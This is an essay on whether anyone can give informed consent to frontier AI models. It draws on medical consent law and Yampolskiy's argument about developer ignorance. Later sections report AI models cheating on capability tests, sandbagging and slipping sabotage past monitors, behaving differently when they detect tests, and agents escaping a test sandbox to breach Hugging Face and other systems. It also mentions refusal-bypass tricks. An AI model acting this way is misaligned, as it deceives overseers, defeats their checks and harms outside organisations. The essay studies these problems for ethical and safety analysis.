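# Can anyone give informed consent to AI systems that their developers do not fully understand?

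## What is informed consent, and what makes it valid?

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely after being told, and understanding, what matters about the thing they are agreeing to. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol anyone in a drug trial. It is the central requirement of modern medical ethics, and related ideas of consent appear in contract law, sexual ethics and political philosophy. Some writers now ask whether anyone can give such consent to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that their developers do not fully understand.

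The systems in question are frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model loses the label once newer models overtake it. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a medical question. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Deployment means making an AI system available for use outside its developer, or letting it act on outside systems. A company deploys a chatbot when it opens it to the public. It also deploys a model that it keeps in-house if it lets the model send requests to other people's websites, even if the model has no customers.

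### What consent does

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon who cuts into a sleeping stranger commits a serious assault, but the same incision is ordinary medicine if the patient has agreed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, if a substantial intervention requires consent and lacks it, nobody may carry it out, even if it would help the patient, her doctors recommend it and other people would benefit. Similarly, in American law, treatment that the patient has not authorised may amount to battery, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

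Consent removes only one objection to an act. A patient who agrees to surgery has not agreed to careless surgery, and in Canterbury v. Spence, Jerry Canterbury sued his surgeon both for operating badly and for failing to warn him. Nor does every act need consent. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency when nobody knows her wishes, and a nurse drawing blood need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for a demanding form of consent is stronger when the intervention is riskier, affects the person's life more, or involves more controversial values or a more private part of the body, and when the practitioner has greater conflicts of interest and less supervision.

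### From Nuremberg to Belmont

For most of the history of medicine, doctors recognised no such duty. One Hippocratic text advised physicians to conceal most things from their patients.

The modern rule on consent in research came out of the trial at Nuremberg, after the Second World War, of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The tribunal needed standards to judge them by. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) lists ten, and the first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Subjects must have the legal capacity to consent and must choose without force, fraud or deceit. They must also know enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision", so the experimenter has to explain beforehand the nature, duration, purpose and method of the experiment, and all hazards "reasonably to be expected". Whoever starts or directs the experiment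 is personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent. Consent is only one of the Code's safeguards, and most of the others apply even when the subject is willing. For instance, the Code rules out experiments where there is reason in advance to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when physicians experiment on themselves.

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, followed with its *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), a statement of ethical principles for medical research on humans. The association has amended it repeatedly, most recently in October 2024. In *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024), it listed obtaining informed consent among the areas of substantive change.

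In 1974, a United States law created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on human subjects. The American abuses it had to consider included the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) names respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the basic principles of research ethics, and derives the need for consent from respect for persons. It divides the consent process into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Fuller lists add the person's competence to decide and the act of authorising, for a total of five conditions.

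### The five conditions in an operation and a drug trial

Canterbury's operation shows how several of these conditions can fail at once. In December 1958, when he was nineteen, he had severe back pain. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he would need a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra. Spence later testified that about one percent of laminectomies could be expected to result in paralysis. Canterbury and his mother testified that Spence had not told them about this risk. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Nine years later he still walked on crutches. It remained in dispute whether the surgery, the fall or the original state of his spine had caused his disability.

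In a hypothetical but ordinary drug trial, researchers give half the volunteers a new medicine and the other half a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same. None of the volunteers know which pill they are taking.

Competence is the capacity, in law and in fact, to make the decision. Canterbury was below the age of majority, which helps explain why his mother's agreement was relevant. In the trial, a healthy adult easily qualifies, but a volunteer with advanced dementia may not. In such cases, the Belmont commission wanted researchers to seek permission from someone likely to understand the person's situation and act in their interest. It also wanted researchers to honour the person's own objections, unless the study offered a therapy unavailable elsewhere.

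Disclosure is what the person asking for consent must tell the other person. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". He thought it bad practice to mention the one percent risk, because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. In the trial, the researchers must explain the procedures and their purpose, the risks and hoped-for benefits, and any alternative treatment. They must also tell volunteers that they may ask questions and leave at any time.

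A volunteer can be told all of this and still not understand it, so understanding is a separate condition. Many participants in placebo-controlled trials don't appreciate that they might not get the drug, or that the trial is meant to gain knowledge and may not improve their own health. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception, and it leads people to overestimate the benefits of taking part and underestimate the risks. Disclosure arguably exists for the sake of understanding, since a physician who specialises in the relevant disease can skip the explanation because she already knows it. But some consent forms list so many serious risks that few people can take them in, and it seems wrong to drop some of those risks to make the form readable. Disclosure may therefore also serve openness and accountability. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand for consent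 to count.

Consent must also be voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers understand coercion roughly as a threat that refusing will leave a person much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. Canterbury faced no such threat. In the trial, voluntariness can be in doubt if a doctor recruits her own patients and they fear worse care if they refuse, even if she never suggested it. A harder case is the volunteer who joins only because he is too poor to get a life-saving drug any other way. Some writers hold that his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But a rich patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death has no decent alternative either, and it would be absurd to forbid her doctor to give it to her. One way out is to count consent as involuntary only when the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's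 options. The offer of a place in a trial doesn't do this, unlike a robber's "your money or your life".

Finally, authorisation is the act of giving permission. A person can give it by signing a form or by holding out an arm to a nurse with a syringe, because convention gives the gesture its meaning. Silence is a weaker form of authorisation when no such convention exists. When officials "presume" consent to organ donation from everyone who has not opted out, critics call the consent a fiction. In Canterbury's case, witnesses disagreed about whether his mother had consented by telephone, and she signed the hospital's form only after the operation.

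### How much must a doctor tell?

Before cases like Canterbury's, doctors seeking consent generally told patients only what another doctor might have told them, according to a Valley News article on his lawsuit. Lawyers call this the professional standard. Most American courts that had considered the question accepted it, and required a patient suing over a missing warning to show that doctors in the area customarily gave one.

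The D.C. Circuit refused to follow them. The judges doubted that any real custom existed, given how much patients differ, and suspected that medical witnesses would present their own opinions as the profession's custom. Their deeper objection was that the professional standard let physicians alone decide what to reveal, although the patient was entitled to decide what happened to his body. They held doctors to what is reasonable under the circumstances and sent the case back for a new trial. *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary from AORN, an American association of surgical nurses, records that the second jury found against Canterbury. But the appeals court's decision became the classic statement of the reasonable-patient standard, which requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent.

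British courts took longer. Nadine Montgomery, whose case led to the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), was diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting her first child in 1999. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention it. The obstetrician testified that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely even when dystocia occurred, and that if doctors warned women about it "everyone would ask for a caesarean section". During the delivery the baby lost oxygen for up to twelve minutes, and he has cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts applied the professional standard and found for the health board, because they thought the relevant risk was the tiny one of grave injury and a responsible body of doctors would not have mentioned it.

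The obstetrician's own evidence undermines that reasoning, because if nearly every diabetic patient would have changed her decision on hearing about the risk, the risk mattered to the decision. The Supreme Court dropped the professional standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). According to PNBA's note on the case, written for British lawyers in professional negligence, doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of alternative treatments and of material risks. A material risk is one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think significant. A third, stricter standard would require doctors to disclose whatever this particular patient would find relevant, given her own, perhaps unusual, values.

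Dr. Spence and Montgomery's obstetrician each knew a risk figure that they did not tell the patient. In both cases, the court was dealing with missing information that the doctor could have supplied in a sentence or two.

The Belmont commission thought that neither legal standard for disclosure suited research. Customary disclosure is unsuitable because researchers study things that are not yet commonly understood. The reasonable patient standard is also unsuitable because a volunteer takes on risks that her own care does not require and may want to know much more about them. The commission instead suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard, based on someone who can decide whether to take part while knowing that the procedure is unnecessary for her care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it.

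### What consent is for

Philosophers have proposed at least seven justifications for requiring informed consent. The most important to distinguish are protection from harm, control over one's own life and the preservation of trust, because they lead to different conclusions about cases where consent is missing or flawed.

One argument for informed consent is that it protects patients, who know their own interests better and care about them more than any doctor does. The right to refuse shields them from overconfident clinicians and hurried researchers. But if protection is the only purpose of consent, other safeguards may work better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of studies that use anonymised health records. The main danger is a data breach, which few patients can assess, so good security and democratic decisions about the remaining risk would protect them better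 than asking for their consent.

Protecting patients from harm cannot explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion that would save his life. The natural explanation is that he has the right to control what happens to his body and his life. On this view, a person can be wronged even if he is perfectly safe. But a person can exercise this control without being well informed. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. Doctors still may not operate on him by force. Ignorance that would make consent invalid often does not invalidate a refusal.

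According to the argument from trust, consent matters because of its effects on people other than the patient. People take medical advice, register as organ donors and volunteer for studies because they expect doctors not to deceive them or act behind their backs, and each violation that comes to light puts this trust at risk. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill conclude that, to restore trust and deter abuse, patients need ready access to the facts in case they suspect something, but don't need to absorb every risk in advance. Trust can't be the only reason to require consent, since a violation that nobody ever discovers still wrongs the patient. But it is plausibly part of the reason, and it explains why even a medically harmless deception can do lasting damage.

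### What consent covers, and how it ends

People consent to an act as it is described to them. A man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose. A drug-trial volunteer agrees to take a particular drug, in a specified way, for a specified study. If researchers secretly tested a second compound on her, her consent would not cover it. Bioethicists are wary of blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best. Still, no description can include every detail, and some permissions are deliberately broad. Since 2018, US federal rules have let people who give blood in one trial authorise its use in any future trial.

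Patients and research volunteers can also withdraw their consent. They can normally stop an invasive procedure if they change their minds, whereas someone who sells a car cannot take it back after signing the contract. This suggests that consent in medicine secures continuing control as well as initial permission. The right to withdraw has expanded over time. *The Nuremberg Code* let subjects end an experiment once they had reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible to them. By 1979, the Belmont commission listed an offer to let subjects withdraw at any time among the usual items of disclosure. Some ethicists argue that nobody can waive this right, so an agreement to join a trial with no exit would be void from the start. What withdrawal can achieve depends on the intervention. The volunteer can stop taking the pills on the second day, but Canterbury could not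 have withdrawn from a laminectomy once Spence had removed the bone.

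## Why would nobody be able to consent to these AI systems?

Canterbury and Montgomery each lacked a fact that their doctor knew. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies whether people can control advanced AI, believes that nobody knows the missing facts about AI, so nobody can disclose them. He concluded that nobody can consent to these systems during an exchange about cars with Lex Fridman in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2024).

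Yampolskiy asked whether society would allow cars if someone invented them today and announced that they would kill 100,000 Americans a year. Fridman put the deaths at 30,000 to 40,000 and said that most people, thinking rationally, would accept those deaths for the benefits. Yampolskiy replied that nobody can make this kind of decision without data. If advanced AI is unpredictable, unexplainable and uncontrollable, as he claims, then people may have some idea of how much wealth it could bring but not of how many people it could kill. Releasing it would be an experiment on eight billion people who have not consented. He added that they couldn't consent even if they wanted to, because "they don't understand those things."

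Taken alone, that last remark describes an ordinary problem, since most patients don't understand an operation until someone explains it. Yampolskiy's argument goes further because he thinks the developers, who would have to do the explaining, don't understand the systems either. On Triggernometry (2026), an interview show, he said that most people wrongly assume the creators of AI know how it works. Developers train a model on huge amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour in code, he said, and then study the result much as biologists would study a new species found on an island. His book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), has chapters on each of the three properties in its title but none on consent. His most direct statement of the consent argument seems to be those few sentences to Fridman.

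### Not being asked, and being unable to answer

A more common complaint is that AI companies never asked anyone. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for the South African news site Daily Maverick, quotes Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, as saying that six people are determining the future for eight billion without their consent. According to Harris, the leaders of the top AI companies will say they see an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance of human extinction, and are willing to take the bet. "Did they ask us?" he said. He also wondered whether the eight billion know that the leaders believe this. In The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Expert*, he similarly accused the companies of discussing one future in private while the public hears about another.

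Harris objects to the lack of disclosure and authorisation. Companies could remedy the first by publishing what they believe, and governments could remedy the second by holding a vote. Sidley wants a vote, although he admits that he has no idea what question would be on the ballot.

If the companies disclosed everything they knew and all eight billion people voted yes, Harris's complaint would be much weaker. Yampolskiy's would be just as strong, because the voters would have approved something that neither they nor the people who wrote the ballot could adequately describe. Sidley treats the wording of the ballot as a practical difficulty, but on Yampolskiy's view no wording could be good enough.

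Yampolskiy also makes the common complaint that people have not consented. He told Fridman this before saying that they couldn't, and on Triggernometry he asked whether eight billion people agree to the experiment and whether they want their jobs automated. People can give a reasonably informed answer about their jobs, but however they are asked, and however many are asked, they cannot give one about dangers that no expert can describe to them.

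### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Exposing people to serious risk is permissible only with their informed consent.
2. Informed consent to an AI system requires understanding its capabilities and material risks.
3. Nobody has that understanding of frontier models.
4. So nobody can give informed consent to the deployment of frontier models.
5. So deploying them is impermissible.

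Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. If consent requires understanding and nobody understands these systems, then nobody can consent to them, whichever ethics of risk is right. But this doesn't settle whether a company may release a model. Step 5 also requires step 1 and the unstated assumption that deployment exposes people to serious risk.

Accepting step 3 makes that assumption a little harder to defend, because the less anyone knows about a model, the harder it is to show that the model is dangerous. Yampolskiy could reply that a danger nobody can rule out is itself a serious risk. He told Fridman that a test can catch a model lying, but no test can establish that a model will never turn against people later. But a possibility nobody can rule out may not be enough to make a risk "serious" without some reason to think it is more than remote.

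Someone can accept step 4 and still reject step 5. Doctors operate on unconscious patients who cannot consent, and nobody concludes that they should let those patients die. Someone could also reject step 5 by judging AI the way Fridman judged cars. He asked whether the benefits were worth the deaths, not whether every pedestrian had agreed to the risk of being run over. On this view, a person could concede that informed consent is impossible and consider that irrelevant.

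Yampolskiy answers that person by demanding data. If nobody can estimate the harm, nobody can show that the benefits exceed it, so the ignorance that rules out consent also rules out the most obvious substitute for consent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point, placing the burden of understanding on whoever decides about deployment. The decision-maker must understand the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its setting, and the case for thinking the system safe enough. The paper asks for evidence that the decision-maker understands all this, much as a doctor might check that a patient has followed the explanation.

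However, the paper applies the same requirement to a decision *not* to deploy. Without sufficient understanding, neither choice is well justified. Shared ignorance supports a prohibition only when combined with a further principle about who must bear the burden of proof. Yampolskiy seems to hold one, since he told The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast about the future of civilisation, that people should not create things they don't control. Step 1 of the consent argument also supplies such a principle, by making "no" the default until the people at risk say "yes".

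Someone could also reject step 4 and accept step 5. A patient's consent doesn't excuse careless surgery, and a company might act wrongly in releasing a badly tested model even if all its users knew exactly what they were getting. Refuting the consent argument would therefore not show that deployment is acceptable.

### Ignorance now or ignorance forever

Step 3 comes in a weak version, on which nobody understands frontier models at present, and a strong version, on which nobody ever will.

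Yampolskiy bases the weak version on how developers find out what their models can do. He told Fridman that after a company trains a model for six months, working out the model's basic capabilities takes another two or three years. He thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier, probably still had abilities that nobody had discovered. He compared this to a savant who can multiply twenty-digit numbers in his head. Someone could talk to him at length and never learn this, because they wouldn't think to ask.

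The strong version rests on a dilemma about explanation, which Yampolskiy described in *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Suppose an AI system rejects a loan application after weighing a hundred features of the applicant. If the bank tells him that he has bad credit, he can follow the explanation, but it leaves out most of what went into the decision. If the bank gives him all hundred features and their weights, the explanation is complete, but he can't follow it. Yampolskiy thinks that as systems grow more complex, any explanation a human can grasp will leave out more and more. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) adds impossibility results from several fields, including a theorem that no general procedure can test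 arbitrary programs for properties such as safety.

I find the weak version much easier to accept as a premise about frontier models.

The dilemma is about systems far more intelligent than people, and Yampolskiy himself told the Future of Life Institute that the problem could be huge or small depending on the size of that intelligence gap. An explanation can also be incomplete without hiding a material risk. Surgeons simplify their explanations too, and a patient can understand a one percent chance of paralysis without understanding how the operation works.

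If developers' ignorance is temporary, the argument supports waiting until they know more and can tell people what they would be agreeing to. If it is permanent, as the strong version claims, no delay will be long enough. Yampolskiy's policy fits the strong version. He told The Great Simplification that a pause is insufficient and that there must be a permanent ban on general superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in all areas.

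An intermediate position is that developers could eventually understand each model, but only after it is no longer at the frontier. If it takes two or three years to learn what a model can do, newer models will probably have overtaken it by then. The remedy would be to slow development until understanding catches up.

Yampolskiy exempts narrow tools from this argument, such as a program that books flights, because their makers can list the likely mistakes and test for them. For example, they can check that the program never books a departure later than the date the traveller needs to arrive. He would also allow an advanced system that only predicts how proteins fold. He thinks no equivalent list exists for a system that can do original science. Frontier models are general-purpose, so they are at least closer to that kind of system than to a narrow tool.

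### What would refute each step

Emergency surgery is enough to refute step 1 as worded, because it is permissible for surgeons to expose a patient to serious risk without the patient's informed consent. A defender can narrow the principle, perhaps to risks that people run for someone else's benefit, but the narrower version must still forbid releasing a frontier model while allowing people to drive.

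Step 2 is false if people can validly consent to something whose important risks are unknown, as long as they know that those risks are unknown. The Belmont commission's "reasonable volunteer" suggests that they can, since he decides knowing that perhaps nobody fully understands the procedure. Writers on AI disagree about how serious the difficulty is. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is about people's consent to the use of their data, holds that the complexity of many AI systems makes the necessary transparency practically impossible. *Generative AI in Medicine* (2024) treats it as an open challenge how doctors can inform patients about models that even their creators don't fully understand. It also suggests that AI could make consent forms easier to read. That would only help patients understand what experts already know.

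Yampolskiy has said he would change his mind about step 3, and agree that training could go ahead, if developers could register a model's exact capabilities before training it and got all of them right. This is a very demanding test. Spence knew roughly how often laminectomies led to paralysis, but not whether Canterbury's would. His duty to warn concerned the general risk and didn't require him to predict the outcome.

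Fridman thought that developers could foresee the kinds of risk a new model would bring, if not the exact risks, because each model improves on the last by increments. Yampolskiy answered that the danger lies in a general capability to learn, like a child's. He argued that a model that wasn't extremely capable when developers tested and deployed it might become much more dangerous as it took in more data from the real world. Earlier, he had suggested that a model might become superintelligent partway through training, before anyone had tested it, using the then-unreleased GPT-5 as a hypothetical example. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and was not superintelligent, which is some evidence for Fridman's view, though one release without such a jump doesn't show that later models will be safe.

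A more recent case supports both sides of the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he had published work in 2012 on how AI would escape from confinement, and that the predictions were "spot on". If researchers foresaw this kind of danger fourteen years in advance, developers could have warned people about it, but the prediction didn't include how likely an attack was, who would be attacked or how badly. Yampolskiy worries about what else the agents may have done that nobody has yet detected.

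Step 4 can also fail if "understanding" means different things in steps 2 and 3. It is plausible that consent requires understanding the material risks, and that nobody can trace how a frontier model reaches its decisions. But together these claims don't show that consent is impossible. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works. The argument succeeds only if developers are also ignorant of the risks that the mechanism produces.

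## What do the developers of frontier models know and not know about them?

Step 3 of the argument is that nobody understands frontier models. That could mean that nobody knows how a model produces its outputs, what it can do, how it will behave in use, or how its wide use will affect society. Developers know more about some of these than others. To warn people, developers need to know how a model will behave more than they need to know how it works, because the warning has to describe its behaviour.

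### Why a trained model differs from written software

A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives this example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A frontier model's abilities come from training, not from code written for each one. Developers choose the network's design, collect huge amounts of text and other data, and set a goal, such as predicting the next word. A training procedure then adjusts the strength of billions or trillions of connections in the network until the model does well at that goal.

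As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that over 100 experts worked on, a model that predicts words well is only partly the helpful and accurate product that a company wants. Developers therefore add further training, for instance to make the model refuse dangerous requests, but this training doesn't always carry over to new situations. People have got round such refusals by asking in a language that was rare in the training data, or by putting the request in the past tense.

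Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, says these systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, light, water and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. When ordinary software has a fault, an engineer can usually look for the line of code that causes it. A trained model contains no such line, so developers mostly find faults by using the model and watching what happens.

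### How a model produces an output

Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. This is partly because a model spreads its information about any one thing across many parts of the network, which makes it hard to find the part responsible for a given behaviour.

Researchers have made some progress. By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as hedging, or music that expresses discontent. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the model uses that feature. They also traced how a model names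 the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin. In another experiment, one team deliberately built a flaw into a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of these tools.

Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is about three percent. Bengio and colleagues add that methods for looking inside models rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. Still, Amodei said he would bet that within five to ten years these methods would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, which would make this part of developers' ignorance temporary.

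Another source of evidence, which is easier to use, is the chain of thought, the text of intermediate steps that many recent models produce before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of trouble, but it seems to be becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. The safety experts in a Fortune report (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take its new design further, until humans could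 not read the models' reasoning at all.

OpenAI found its newer model harder to inspect in this respect than its older one, even though people usually understand a technology better the longer they work with it.

Amodei argues that because developers can't see how a model works, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and so they struggle to rule it out. That is true only if they have no other way to predict it. Doctors often estimate the risks of a treatment by counting what happened to earlier patients, whether or not they can explain the results. Developers could do something similar if they could measure what their models can do and trust their tests to show what the models will do.

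### What a model can do

Developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, and the results can be surprising. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies knew which danger to look for but not whether their models posed it. Some dangers are also awkward to test for, because the tester would have to prompt the model to take part in the dangerous activity.

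Even harmless abilities can be difficult to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to find the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks, which take humans from a few minutes to a day.

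Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (less than two working days to more than five working years). METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

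The three figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The lowest is most relevant to someone who wants to know how well Sol does honest work, and the highest to someone worried about what Sol can achieve by any means. Even without a good measurement, METR judged from other test results that OpenAI shared, and from the long-term trend in AI, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not fully automate AI research. So experts can sometimes set an upper limit on a particular danger when they can't measure the ability behind it, and a developer could tell the public about that limit. The weak point in METR's reasoning is its reliance on the trend, which would be least reliable for a model that departed from it.

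Outsiders must also take some of this on trust. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in the world. They describe a study of models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the unadjusted models. A developer who published those scores would have given users accurate information but omitted what they most needed to know. OpenAI had a similar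 problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, found that models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

A model, unlike a pill in a drug trial, may behave differently in a test than outside it, because many models can tell when they are being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In an early sign of it, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a test that someone might have inserted a sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

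In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to say which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

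These scores measure how well a model can sort records when asked. They don't measure how often a model detects a test unprompted, or whether detecting one changes its behavior. There is some evidence on both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's published figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that it might be in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. The true rate may be higher, since a model can detect a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones internally.

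*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signal that it was being tested, which changed its compliance with harmful requests. These experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the signal affects the behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

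Developers can't correct for this simply by lowering their safety scores. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it has detected a test, but it may also behave badly because it has detected that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Developers may therefore be unable to tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

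Not knowing whether a model's test results hold outside the test seems to be the most serious gap for anyone seeking informed consent. A developer that doesn't know how a model works can still report test results, but it has much less to report if those results might not hold elsewhere.

### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their models had got out of test environments and into other people's computers. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face.

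OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether its agents, models that can take actions on a computer, could find and exploit security flaws on their own. It expected them to stay inside a closed environment, but they got out and looked for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

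Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, the agents had exploited a flaw in a machine underneath their test environment, and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud.

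About a month before a security alert on 27 June, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Staff traced the alert to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the people who missed warnings and left gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the effort to make models act as their developers intend.

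If people ignored what they knew, the attack is weaker evidence for Yampolskiy's view. From late May, somebody at OpenAI knew that agents were breaking their restrictions and could have said so, which is more like Spence's silence than ignorance shared by every expert. However, the staff who let the test run probably didn't foresee an attack on another company, or they would have stopped it. OpenAI also learned only later, from its investigation, that its training may have accidentally encouraged agents to break their restrictions. When the tools that agents were supposed to use didn't work, some agents exploited their surroundings instead, and the training procedure rewarded them for finishing the task.

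Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes misconfigured tests dating back to April. Misconfiguration is a human mistake too, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the first one.

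The models entered these organisations without any developer having decided that they should. Consent normally authorises something that another person has chosen to do. Because there was no such choice here, nobody would have thought to ask for consent.

### What wide use does to society

No test before release could show what happens when hundreds of millions of people use a model for years. That depends on how they use it, how their employers respond, and what they stop doing for themselves, and developers have no special expertise in any of these.

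Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs that demand for early-career workers was falling in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, and others expect automation to push down both employment and wages.

There is less evidence on how AI affects people's thinking and relationships. Some early studies suggest that relying on AI weakens critical thinking and makes people too ready to trust its output. Tens of millions of people use "companion" apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, and a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with others. But chatbots designed for mental health support can help people manage depression slightly to moderately better. Few studies have followed users for long, and researchers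 disagree on how to define the autonomy that AI might be reducing.

The answers to some of these questions will become clear, but too late for the people who had to decide first. The first car buyers also could not have known what cars would do to cities. If such ignorance made consent impossible, nobody could ever have consented to a new technology that many people went on to use. Such ignorance is therefore a poor reason to object to frontier models in particular, unless their social effects are likely to be much larger or faster.

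Some of the ignorance is also avoidable. Independent researchers can rarely see real conversations between people and chatbots, which the companies hold.

### What developers do know

Bengio and colleagues list several things that developers know and outsiders usually don't: what data they used in training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Companies have some good reasons to keep these facts private, such as security and protecting intellectual property. But a person who lacks them is in Canterbury's position, since the developer already has the facts and could disclose them now.

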